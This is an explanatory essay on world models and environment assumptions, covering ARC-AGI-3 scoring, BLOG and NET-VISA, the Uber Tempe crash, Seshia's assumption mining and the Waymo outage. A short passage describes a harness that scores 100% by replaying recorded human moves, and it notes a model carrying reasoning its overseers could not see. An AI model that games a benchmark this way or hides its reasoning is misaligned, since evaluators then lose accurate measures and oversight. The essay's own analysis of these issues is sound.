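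A network's errors are usually smaller and more widespread. They build up as each prediction feeds the next, and Berger and colleagues found that predictions can drift towards familiar states. A faulty rule is also much harder to find in millions of weights than in a few lines of code. But networks handle continuous quantities well. In preliminary tests on balancing a pole, Pinductor did poorly even though some of its programs had sensible equations, apparently because it struggled to find the right numbers for them.

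### High scores from a wrong model

A player can score well without any model of the game. To show this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. This is one reason it keeps most of its games private.

Private games prevent that trick, but a player can still do well with a wrong model. In Lava, half of Pinductor's runs ended with a program that was wrong about the lava. In the real environment, stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward, but in these programs lava blocks the way like a wall. The average reward was 0.457 with these programs and 0.514 with the exact ones. Six and colleagues show that the same moves are best under both sets of rules, since entering lava is a bad move whether it ends the episode or wastes a step.

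The difference would matter if the floor became slippery. A program that treats lava as a wall predicts that an agent sliding into it will stay in place, so a planner using that program would rate walking along the edge as safe. The original scores would not have revealed this error.

ARC-AGI-3 scores have the same limit. They show that a model found efficient moves in the situations it met while playing games with fixed rules and definite goals. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which would be hard without some accurate knowledge of the rules. But its score doesn't show what it would have predicted for moves it never made, or whether its predictions were all consistent with a single world. Researchers have tested for that kind of consistency in a network trained on taxi rides. ARC Prize could read the notes Astra kept in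 the Standard harness, but in the run that scored 99.9%, the model also carried forward private reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

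## Unknown objects: seismic events and a pedestrian on a dark road

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game can see the coloured blocks but has to work out what each one does. A seismologist has to infer how many earthquakes and explosions there were from only the records of shaking ground. Tremors at two stations may come from one event or two, and a third tremor may be local noise.

Russell (2015) reports in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that in 2002 the search engine CiteSeer listed over 120 distinct books by him and his co-author Peter Norvig, far more than the two had written. Authors misspell titles and abbreviate names, and CiteSeer had counted many of the variants as separate books.

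Most formal languages for describing the world rule this problem out by assuming that different names refer to different things, as in the planner PKS, and that only named things exist, which is related to the closed-world assumption in planning. Suppose a database records that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. Under both assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, he has at least one, since William and Junior may be the same person, and there is no upper limit. An open-universe probability model drops both assumptions and assigns a probability to each possibility.

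### Statements that create objects

*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for writing such models. A BLOG model (short for Bayesian logic) describes how to build a possible world one random choice at a time. In ordinary probability models, these choices determine only the properties of things already on a list, but BLOG also has number statements, which determine how many things there are.

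Milch (2007), in *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, starts with an urn that holds an unknown number of blue and green balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this three times. The model builds a world in five steps:

1. Every world contains two colours and four draws, which the model lists as guaranteed objects.
2. The number statement `#Ball ~ Poisson[6]()` adds a random number of balls, six on average.
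3. Each ball becomes blue or green with equal probability.
4. Each draw picks one of the existing balls at random.
5. The observer records the right colour with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2.

The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of the choices that built it. Bayes' rule can then be used to calculate, from the recorded colours, things such as how many balls there are likely to be, or how likely it is that the first two draws picked the same ball. Every BLOG model defines exactly one probability distribution, as long as the choices don't depend on one another in a circle.

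The number of possible worlds grows quickly. Russell describes a small model with one to three regions and up to four houses in each. A region either has an earthquake or doesn't. Each house may or may not be burgled, and its alarm may or may not ring. That allows 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 versions of one region, and 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds in all.

### One ball or two

A smaller urn shows the whole calculation. It holds one or two balls, with equal probability, and each ball is blue or green with equal probability. The observer never mistakes a colour. The observer draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and sees blue both times.

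| Contents of the urn | Prior | Chance of two blue draws | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue ball | 1/4 | 1 | 4/16 |
| One green ball | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Two blue balls | 1/8 | 1 | 2/16 |
| One blue, one green | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Two green balls | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 7/16, of which 4/16 comes from the urn with one ball, so the probability of a single ball has risen from 1/2 to 4/7. The two draws picked different balls only if the urn has two balls, both are blue and the second draw picked the other ball. The probability of this is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16. Dividing by 7/16 gives 1/7, so the probability that they picked the same ball is 6/7.

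More draws of the same colour add little. After ten blue draws in a row, the probability that there is only one ball is 0.666. It can never exceed 2/3, however long the run, because draws from two blue balls look exactly like draws from one. The number of balls is therefore not identifiable from such a run. But a single green draw after a blue one proves that there are two balls.

That proof holds only if the observer never misjudges a color. With Milch's error rate of 20%, one blue and one green observation raise the probability of two balls only from 0.50 to 0.56, since the observer may have seen the same ball twice and misjudged its color once.

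The answer also depends on the prior. If the urn initially held one ball with probability 0.9, two blue draws would raise that to 0.92 instead of 4/7. Carbonetto, Kisyński and colleagues (2005), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic*, object that in many domains nobody can reasonably supply a prior on the number of objects. They replace it with a Dirichlet process, in which the next observation after N earlier ones comes from a new object with probability α/(α + N). The user has to choose only α, but this choice is still an assumption about the number of objects, though one that adapts as observations arrive. The expected number of distinct objects in 100 observations is about 5 with α = 1 and about 16 with α = 5.

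### Earthquakes from arrival times

Milch's radar example is closer to practical use. An unknown number of aircraft fly through an area, and each may produce a blip on the screen at each moment. Some blips are false alarms that no aircraft produced. The aircraft are objects that generate other objects, the blips, and the task is to infer the aircraft from the blips, including any aircraft that have produced none. Astronomers similarly inferred Neptune's existence from the movements of Uranus.

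Monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty involves this problem on a global scale. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and a data centre in Vienna collects signals from about 120 seismic stations to check for violations. Software at each station records an "arrival" when the ground suddenly shakes more than its recent average. As many as 90% of these arrivals are false. A second program then groups the rest into events. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reports that the existing program missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and that about half of the events it reported were spurious. Human analysts corrected its output.

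NET-VISA, their replacement, is an open-universe model of the Earth's seismic activity. It has these parts:

- **Events** occur at random at an average rate of 4.6 an hour. Their depth is uniform down to 700 km, and each step of one magnitude makes them ten times rarer.
- **Locations** follow the historical record with a weight of 0.999. The remaining 0.001 is spread evenly over the whole globe.
- **True arrivals** come from 14 types of seismic wave. Each event produces at most one arrival of each type at each station, with a probability that depends on its magnitude, depth and distance.
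- **False arrivals** occur at a rate specific to each station. Some follow in the tail of an earlier signal.

The weight of 0.001 allows for explosions, which can happen where no earthquake ever has. At 4.6 events an hour, it amounts to one event every nine days at a place chosen regardless of where past events occurred. If the weight were zero, the model might be unable to recognise a bomb test in a quiet region, however clear the signals were.

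The older program located events using the stations that had detected them, while NET-VISA also takes into account the stations that detected nothing. Suppose three arrivals are each 30 times more likely if they come from a proposed event than if they are noise, and the prior odds of such an event are 1 to 2,000. The odds are then 30³/2,000, or 13.5 to 1 in favour. But suppose two stations near the proposed location recorded nothing, although each had a 90% chance of detecting a real event. Each non-detection divides the odds by ten, leaving them at 0.135 to 1, so the event is probably not real.

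NET-VISA searches for the best explanation by repeatedly altering a candidate list of events. It adds new events by treating single arrivals as the first wave from each. It reassigns arrivals between events, and tries 100 random changes to an event's place, depth, time and magnitude, keeping the best. Finally, it deletes any event whose odds, calculated as above, are below one.

The output is the most probable list, without the probabilities of the alternatives. This is like reporting "one ball" in the urn example and leaving out the 3/7 chance of two. Arora, Russell and Sudderth accept this because it allows a direct comparison with the older program.

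In that comparison, on seven days of data not used to train the model, NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events and reported no more false ones. Russell reports that of 27,294 events in 2009 with magnitudes between 3 and 4, the older program missed 27.4% (about 7,500) and NET-VISA missed 11.1% (about 3,000). When North Korea tested a nuclear device in February 2013, NET-VISA estimated a location 0.75 km from the tunnel entrance.

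The seven-day test treated the analysts' final bulletin as the truth, so a real event that NET-VISA detected but the analysts missed counted against NET-VISA. This may have happened often, since when its results were checked against dense regional networks, NET-VISA found up to 50% more real events than the analysts' bulletins listed. The model assumes that events are independent, which is not true of aftershocks. Even so, an outside evaluation by the data centre found that NET-VISA could keep up with the thousands of aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in near real time.

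The data centre began running NET-VISA alongside the older program in July 2017, and its analysts started using the results in January 2018. As of January 2020, NET-VISA supplemented the older program but had not replaced it.

### The cost of searching through worlds

NET-VISA needed its own search procedure. BLOG comes with a general method that works for any model, which was supposed to make custom procedures unnecessary. The method moves at random from one possible world to another, changing one feature at a time, and visits probable worlds more often. The share of visits eventually gives the right probabilities, but this can take a very long time.

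The problem with the original version was that it drew new values for a feature without using the evidence, then usually rejected them because they didn't fit. Suppose a ball can weigh anything from 0 to 100 g, and a scale accurate to about 1 g reads 61.8 g. Only about 4% of values drawn this way fall within 2 g of the reading.

Gibbs sampling avoids this by choosing among the possible values in proportion to how well each explains the evidence. In an open universe, however, changing one value can change what exists. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2010) uses a radar model in which helicopters have a rotor length and planes don't. Swapping only the label would leave a plane with a rotor length or a helicopter without one. The paper's algorithm first removes everything that exists only because of the current label. It then completes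 a separate world for each label and chooses between them, keeping the radar blips attached to the aircraft throughout.

In this example, the new sampler found the right answer in less than a second, while two samplers without the method were not close after 30 seconds. The gain was smaller in other examples. For the urn with weighed balls, all the improvement came from more efficient code, because the program could not yet apply Gibbs sampling to continuous quantities.

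Five years later, Russell still judged general-purpose inference too slow for most real applications. Researchers working on Markov logic networks, a rival approach, replied that many efficient algorithms already existed. Markov logic attaches weights to logical rules, and Russell objects that weights learned with one number of objects may not work with another. Adding irrelevant objects to a scene can change the network's predictions by any amount.

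Ge, Juba and Nilsson (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, guarantee speed by computing bounds on probabilities and averages instead of a full distribution. Their method can handle an infinite universe because objects without names are interchangeable. A rule that mentions three objects needs only three anonymous stand-ins, in addition to the named objects, to cover every case. With 100 named objects, that makes at most 103³ substitutions, or about 1.1 million.

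The running time is polynomial only if the number of objects that a rule can mention and the complexity of the algebra in the proof both stay fixed. Nobody knows in advance how complex the algebra must be for a given question. The method also can't represent independence, which the urn calculation used when it gave two blue balls a prior of 1/8. If a model states only that each ball is blue half the time, the two colours might always match or never match. The probability that the urn holds only one ball, after two blue draws, could then be anything from 1/2 to 2/3.

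### A new object at every change of label

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a wide road. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructed what the software had computed. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was then travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 m away, more than four times the distance it needed to stop on a dry road.

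| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to her | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Stationary and along the left lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
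| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions, but it stopped using them whenever the object's class changed. After each change, the object had no usable history, so the software treated it as stationary. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers 3.6 m, about the width of a traffic lane, in the time between the table's second row and its first "bicycle" row. The predictions left out this sideways movement even though the sensors had recorded it.

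In BLOG's terms, the software had to decide whether two observations shared a source. Suppose a classifier gives a wrong label one time in five, while the chance that one object vanishes and another appears in the same spot a moment later is one in 1,000. The odds that a "vehicle" and the "bicycle" that follows it are the same object are then about 200 to 1. A model like the one for radar keeps the position and velocity with the object and treats the label as another uncertain property, so a change of label doesn't erase the path. Uber changed its software after the crash to keep an object's history when its class changed.

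The second assumption was about where people cross the road. The software had a class for pedestrians, but it gave a pedestrian the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was not near one. NET-VISA's designers faced the same problem with explosions in quiet regions, and reserved a thousandth of the probability for events anywhere on Earth. A driving system could likewise reserve a small probability for people crossing anywhere. The right size is harder to choose for a car, which has to decide within seconds whether to brake, whereas the Vienna data centre publishes its main automatic bulletin six hours after the signals arrive and then has people check it.

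Better tracking might have prevented the collision, but the Board also identified other failures. Once the software detected the danger, it delayed emergency braking for one second, as it was designed to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the Board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

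### Kinds of thing that no one declared

A BLOG model can add a seventh ball or a thousandth earthquake, but it can't add a new type of object. Every model declares its types in its first lines, and Milch specifies that each object in any possible world must either be guaranteed or come from a number statement. If a flock of birds crosses the radar, the model can only classify the blips as aircraft or false alarms. False alarms are scattered, but these blips move steadily, so the model will probably report a slow aircraft.

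A catch-all type partly solves this problem, and Uber's software had one called "other". But each type also needs a rule for how its objects move, and the software assumed that "other" objects stay where they are. A more cautious rule would assume that an unclassified object might continue at its measured speed or turn in any direction, although the car would then brake more often for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

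Alternatively, the system could invent the missing type. Russell notes that BLOG can learn the numbers in a model without extra machinery, but that little was known about how to generate new predicates and functions with a feasible amount of computation. Language models now write programs such as Pinductor's and can define new classes of object, though in Pinductor's experiments a template named the parts of a state.

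When an agent revises its types, its goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the list of states or things that a model includes. If an agent's goal is a score for each state in its old model, and a better model has different states, the agent has no scores for the new states and can't use its goal to plan.

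De Blanc suggests translating the scores. For models with a finite number of states, the agent looks for a probabilistic mapping between old and new states that makes the two models' dynamics agree as closely as possible. Each new state then receives the average score of the old states it maps to.

In a simple case, a robot's old model of the office fire door has two states, open and shut. An open door shuts within a minute with probability 0.25, and a shut one stays shut. The robot scores 1 for each minute the door is shut and 0 otherwise. A better sensor then reveals a third state, in which the door is closed but not latched. Within a minute, an unlatched door latches with probability 0.625 or swings open with probability 0.375. A half-and-half mixture of "shut" and "open" in the old model behaves the same way, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The mapping therefore gives an unlatched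 door a score of 0.5.

That number follows from how the door moves, but the robot's owners may have cared about something else. An unlatched door may be worth almost nothing if they wanted it shut to hold back a fire, but nearly as much as a latched one if they wanted to stop a draught. The old model did not need to separate these purposes, because both gave the same score in each of its two states.

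## Deriving a self-driving car's assumptions about other cars

It took an investigation into the Tempe crash to establish that Uber's software assumed people would cross only near a crosswalk. Introspective environment modelling, which Seshia and colleagues introduced in 2016 and Seshia formalised in 2019, is meant to find such assumptions before a system goes into service. An algorithm analyses the system's controller and sensors to determine which environments the system can handle.

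### An assumption that makes a guarantee true

The problem has three inputs. One is the system S. Another is a sensor model Σ, which is the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce. The last is a specification Φ, such as "the car doesn't hit anything". The output is an environment assumption Ψ such that the system satisfies

> Ψ ⟹ Φ

in every environment consistent with Σ.

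Nobody has a full list of what is on the road, so Ψ and Φ can refer only to the system's own variables, its sensor readings and its commands. The designers want the car to stay clear of every object, which is a property of the environment. They have to replace it with a property that the car can check, such as staying clear of every object its sensors detect over the next few seconds. The replacement works only if the sensors miss nothing that matters. Seshia expects sensors to be easier to model than environments, because there are far fewer types of sensor.

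The implication alone is too easy to satisfy. "There is nothing else on the road" would do for most cars, but it is false every day. At the other extreme, Ψ could be Φ itself, since "there will be no collision" certainly guarantees that there will be no collision. No weaker assumption would work, but a monitor would find it broken only at the moment of impact. Seshia therefore adds three requirements:

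- Ψ should be as weak as possible, so that it rules out few environments.
- It should be cheap to monitor, ideally with a fixed amount of time and memory however long the drive.
- It should break at least T time steps before Φ can fail, so that the car can slow down or a driver can take over.

These requirements can conflict. Seshia and colleagues accept that an assumption may have to be stronger than the weakest one for a car to be able to monitor it and a person to understand it.

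### A car beside a slow lane

In Seshia's first example, an automated car travels at 20 m/s in an empty lane. Five slower cars, A to E, are ahead of it in the lane to its right, and any of them might pull out. A laser scanner measures their positions and speeds without error. Seshia assumes a braking distance of 40 m and says that this gives the car 2 seconds to stop. Cars C, D and E are more than 40 m away, so the automated car can stop before it reaches them, whatever they do. For the other two, the assumption is

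> v_A < 1 m/s and v_B < 0.5 m/s

where v is a car's sideways speed. The automated car checks this again every few milliseconds.

Seshia doesn't derive the two limits, but they fit his other figures. Lanes are 3 m wide and cars are up to 2 m wide, so two cars centered in adjacent lanes are at least 1 m apart. A car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s closes a 1 m gap in 2 seconds. At 1 m/s it takes 1 second, which is how long the automated car would take to reach car A if A were 20 m ahead.

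The figure of 2 seconds is wrong. A car that covers 40 m in 2 seconds averages 20 m/s, its starting speed, so it hasn't braked at all. If it brakes uniformly to a stop over that distance, it averages 10 m/s and needs 4 seconds. Stopping in 2 seconds would take only 20 m but require a grip slightly above 1, more than the 0.8 of the dry road in the braking example.

| | Seshia's figures | Uniform braking over 40 m |
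|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 2 s | 4 s |
| Sideways limit for a car up to 40 m ahead | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Time to reach car A, if it is 20 m ahead | 1 s | 1.17 s |
| Sideways limit for car A | 1 m/s | 0.85 m/s |

Suppose the slow lane is barely moving and car B, 35 m ahead, drifts sideways at 0.45 m/s. This is within Seshia's limit, so the monitor raises no alarm. Even if the automated car brakes at once, it reaches B after 2.6 seconds, still travelling at 7 m/s. By then B has drifted 1.16 m and is in the way. The limit was correctly derived from the stopping time, so checking the logic would not have revealed the error, which lies in the figures used.

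Another weakness of the corrected limit is that it assumes each car keeps its current sideways speed. If B is driving straight and then swerves at 1 m/s, the monitor immediately detects that the assumption has been broken. But the automated car is 2.6 seconds away and needs 4 seconds to stop, so braking alone cannot prevent a collision. The automated car would have to steer away, or Ψ would also have to limit how suddenly other drivers can turn.

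### Keeping another car in sight

Seshia worked out those limits by hand. In his second example, from *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014), an algorithm derives the assumption along with the controller.

The road is a grid with two lanes of five squares each. Squares 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 form one lane, and squares 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 run beside them. Car A, the automated one, starts on square 4, directly behind car B on square 6. Car C is on square 1. In each step, A and C can move up to two squares forward and B can move one. Car A can see two squares ahead unless another car blocks its view, and it has to keep B in sight without hitting anything. The algorithm works as follows:

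1. **Look for a controller.** The algorithm treats the drive as a game in which the other cars make whichever legal moves are worst for A. If A can always win, it needs no assumption. Here it can't, so the specification is unrealizable. Suppose A has reached square 6, B is on 8 and C is on 5. C can cut in to square 8 as B moves on to 10. C then hides B, and a rule against crossing another car's path keeps A out of square 7.
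2. **Record how the other cars win.** A strategy that lets them force a failure is a counterstrategy. The algorithm draws it as a graph, with a node for each situation and an edge for each possible move. Some failures are dead ends, where A has no legal move. Others are loops, in which the other cars can keep A from its goal forever. The algorithm shrinks each loop to a single node.
3. **Give each edge a weight.** An edge that leads straight to failure has a weight of 1. For any other edge, the weight is a penalty chosen by the designer, times the number of steps to the nearest failure, divided by the number of moves open to the other cars.
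4. **Find the minimum cut.** The algorithm discards every node that is too close to failure to leave T steps of warning. It then finds the set of edges with the smallest total weight whose removal separates the start from every failure.
5. **Turn the cut into conditions.** Each edge in the cut becomes a rule of the form "if the situation is a, then b doesn't come next". The algorithm builds a controller that works as long as these rules hold, plus a monitor that alerts the driver when one breaks. The monitor has to remember only the previous situation.

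With T = 1, the result is three conditions. They all apply when A is on square 4, B on 6 and C on 1, and each rules out one pair of next positions.

| Next position of B | Next position of C | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | B moved ahead, and C reached the square beside B's old one |
| 6 | 3 | B stayed put, and C drew level with A |
| 6 | 5 | B stayed put, and C drew level with B |

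The conditions allow C to move to 3 while B moves to 8, but not while B stands still. Seshia wants assumptions that people can understand, but a driver would struggle to see the reason for this difference.

The weights determine when the warning comes. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and failure is three steps from the start. The other cars have four possible first moves, two of them dangerous, so cutting both has a total weight of 2 × 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.30. Each dangerous move leads to a situation with two possible moves, one of them dangerous, and cutting there has a total weight of 2 × 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.40. The first total is lower, so the algorithm warns after the first move. If the other cars had only the two dangerous first moves, the early cut would have a total weight of 0.60, and the warning would come one step later. Dividing by the number of moves treats every legal move as equally likely, which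 is itself an unchecked assumption about drivers.

Warnings also have to give the driver enough time to react. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so if each step lasts a second, T should be at least 3. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), a survey, points out that comparing the traffic with a counterstrategy avoids alarms when other drivers aren't trying to cause trouble, and that handing control to a person is an option only in some settings.

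### A condition that can never hold

Li and colleagues also give a smaller, abstract example, which one can read as a car at a traffic light. The light turns red again and again. The car must stand still while the light is red, but it must also move again and again. No controller can guarantee both, because the light might stay red forever. The obvious assumption to add is that the light always turns green eventually.

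The algorithm can't produce that assumption, because its conditions compare only one moment with the next. Instead, it extracts three conditions that require the light to be green at every step after the first, which contradicts the premise that the light keeps turning red. The implication Ψ ⟹ Φ is then true only because no environment that fits the premise satisfies Ψ, and the monitor would call the driver at the first red light after the start. Designers therefore need to check that a derived assumption is compatible with what they already believe about the environment.

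The number of possible arrangements also limits the method. Three cars can be placed on ten squares in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways, but five cars can be placed on 100 squares in about 9 billion ways. Seshia acknowledges that an explicit graph is hard to scale up, that the method needs a world divided into squares, and that the sensor model is very simple.

### Learning an assumption from examples

Some simulators are too complicated to turn into a game graph. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, treat the simulator as a black box. They feed it many input traces, which are records of how an input changes over time, and label each trace good or bad according to whether the output met the requirement. Their program then tries logical formulas from shortest to longest, fits the numbers in each with a decision tree, and keeps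 the first that separates good traces from bad ones accurately enough. A search tool then looks for a trace that satisfies the formula but produces a bad output. If it finds one, the program adds that trace to the bad examples and looks for a new formula.

One test used a simulated automatic transmission and required the engine to stay at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the vehicle at or below 120 mph. The program took 28 seconds to learn a formula that requires the throttle to stay below 40.43 between times 240 and 480. The formula correctly classified all 300 training traces and 98% of another 300. It sets no limit on the throttle outside that period, which probably reflects the choice of traces more than the behaviour of engines.

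The method gives weaker assurance than a counterstrategy. Li and colleagues' conditions come with a proof that covers every legal move in their model, while the search tool here can only fail to find a counterexample within its budget. The tool also searches only for bad traces that the formula allows, not for good traces that it forbids. In another test, a component gave unwanted output if a second signal fell below zero within 3 seconds of the first, but the program learned a limit of 5 seconds. Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest that the training traces included no case between 3 and 5 seconds. The formula was stricter than necessary but still scored 100% in training and testing.

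### Assumptions about what a camera reports

Both of Seshia's examples assume accurate sensing. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with a known controller and an untrusted camera system. Its example is an experimental system for steering aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees from it.

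The analysis leaves out the network and allows its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm marks every state in which the plane has left the taxiway or turned too far, then works backwards to find which sequences of estimates could lead there. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption about the network, because a network keeps the plane safe if and only if it produces only those sequences.

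Many wrong estimates are harmless. Three ranges for distance and three for heading give nine possible estimates. If the plane is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine are safe because they make the controller turn left, which is all it needs to do at that moment. One of these three places the plane near the centre.

The assumption stays much smaller than the model of the controller and plane as the estimates become finer. With nine possible estimates, it has 7 states, compared with the model's 99. With 303 possible estimates, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709. Computing the assumption in this larger case takes 82 seconds.

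A plane in service doesn't know its true position, so a monitor has to rely on the estimates alone and be stricter. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed that the monitored system was safe in their model, but the probability that the monitor would stop the plane approached 1 as runs got longer, even with the more accurate of two networks. In one published error model, based on 11,108 images, when the plane was left of the line, the network estimated that it was in the centre 68% of the time. The guarantee covers any network and any lighting, but it depends on the model of how the plane moves, and an error there could undermine it just as the 2-second stop undermined the limits for cars A and B.

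### Splitting the problem into smaller ones

Recent work handles larger systems by dividing them into parts. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) consider a robot that must keep revisiting every part of an area. Uncertainty about each region falls while the robot observes it and rises otherwise. They compute a small safe set for each region in advance, and their monitor checks during the mission that every region is within its set. With ten regions and 100 levels of uncertainty in each, this would require considering 1,000 levels instead of 10²⁰ combinations. If certain independence assumptions hold, the result is exactly the same as that of a monitor for the whole system. They applied their monitor to a real robot in a labyrinth, without access to the workings of its software.

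*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the problem by environment condition. An expert lists conditions such as bright and dark lighting, and the method builds a separate probabilistic model of the network's behaviour in each. It then links these models into sequences, such as a drive from daylight into a tunnel. The method has no model for any condition the expert leaves out, such as fog.

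Driver assistance has also moved beyond warnings. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) derives a controller from a game, as Li and colleagues did, but adds a model of the driver learned from data. The controller can drive normally, give the driver a hint, or override them by braking. Li and colleagues had rejected such overrides as unsafe because the environment is hard to model fully.

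None of these methods produces a complete list of assumptions for a commercial self-driving car. Engineers call the conditions in which such a car should work its operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this domain is difficult to define for a neural network, since engineers often choose machine learning because they can't specify the conditions in full. Some research doesn't address this problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, tests a monitor for perception errors and assumes that another monitor will detect when the car leaves its domain.

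Detecting a broken assumption also doesn't help if the response comes too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for each monitored assumption, the signal, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. It also warns that monitors can fail, for instance when there are more alerts than anyone can handle.

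### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service and, according to Fortune (2025), resumed it on Sunday evening.

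The designers had foreseen dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes request a confirmation check before going ahead. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

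The failed assumption was therefore about the number of requests. On an ordinary day, one car's request has little to do with another's, but a power cut can make hundreds of cars need help within minutes. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, and so answer 40 a minute together. If 50 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request waits five minutes in the queue.

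In Seshia's terms, Φ might be that no car waits more than a minute for an answer, and Ψ that no more than 30 requests are waiting. Ψ is easy to monitor because it needs only a counter. In this example, Ψ would stop being true after three minutes, a minute before Φ did, so cars could begin to pull over before they reached a dark junction. But an algorithm could derive Ψ only if someone had included the queue in the model, since an analysis of one car at one dark traffic light would have found nothing wrong.

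This account comes from Waymo, which doesn't say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about this and other incidents. Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. If the cars then make fewer requests, the queue will be shorter, but safety will depend more on their software being right without a second check. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but doesn't say how many of those crossings a person had confirmed.

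## Recovering a world model from the goals an agent chooses

Seshia's method starts from a controller that engineers can analyse. They may not be able to analyse a trained neural network in the same way, and its owner may not let them look inside it, but they can still give it goals and watch what it does. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is sufficiently capable, its choices are enough to work out the probabilities that govern how its environment changes, to within a known error.

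Planning turns a model and a goal into a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues infer the model from a policy and a goal. The observer has to know the goal because many pairings of a model with a goal fit the same behaviour, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems. For example, if the delivery robot waits beside a shut fire door, it may expect the door to open soon, or it may not mind waiting.

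### What the agent has to be able to do

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its dynamics never change, and that the agent always sees the whole state. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other. The corridor of three cells, A, B and C, meets all these conditions. Adding the flight of stairs would break the last condition, since no push leads back up. The office doesn't meet the conditions either, because the agent can't see the night guard.

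Goals consist of simple targets, such as being in cell C or pushing left, which the agent must hit now, at the next step or eventually. Targets can form a sequence, and a goal can contain several sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of targets in its longest sequence, so "reach A, then reach C" has a depth of 2.

The agent can be imperfect, but on every goal up to depth n, it must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's probability, where δ is its failure rate. If the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 has to achieve it at least 30% of the time. The proof also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action. Nothing else about the agent matters, including how it was trained and whether its preferences are consistent.

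### A choice about ten pushes

Suppose a push right in B reaches C 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot in B. An observer wants to recover that figure from the robot's choices. The robot is in A, and the observer gives it this goal:

> Either push right first and then have at most k of 10 tries succeed, or push left first and then have more than k of 10 tries succeed.

On each try, the robot goes to B and pushes right, and the try succeeds if the robot lands in C. There is no deadline and the robot can always return to B, so a competent robot is certain to complete all ten tries. Only the number of successes, X, is random. The first push commits the robot to one of the two options, so the observer can stop watching after that.

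| k | P(X ≤ k) | P(X > k) | Choice of a perfect agent | Choice of an agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k | More than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than k | Either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k | Either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k | At most k |

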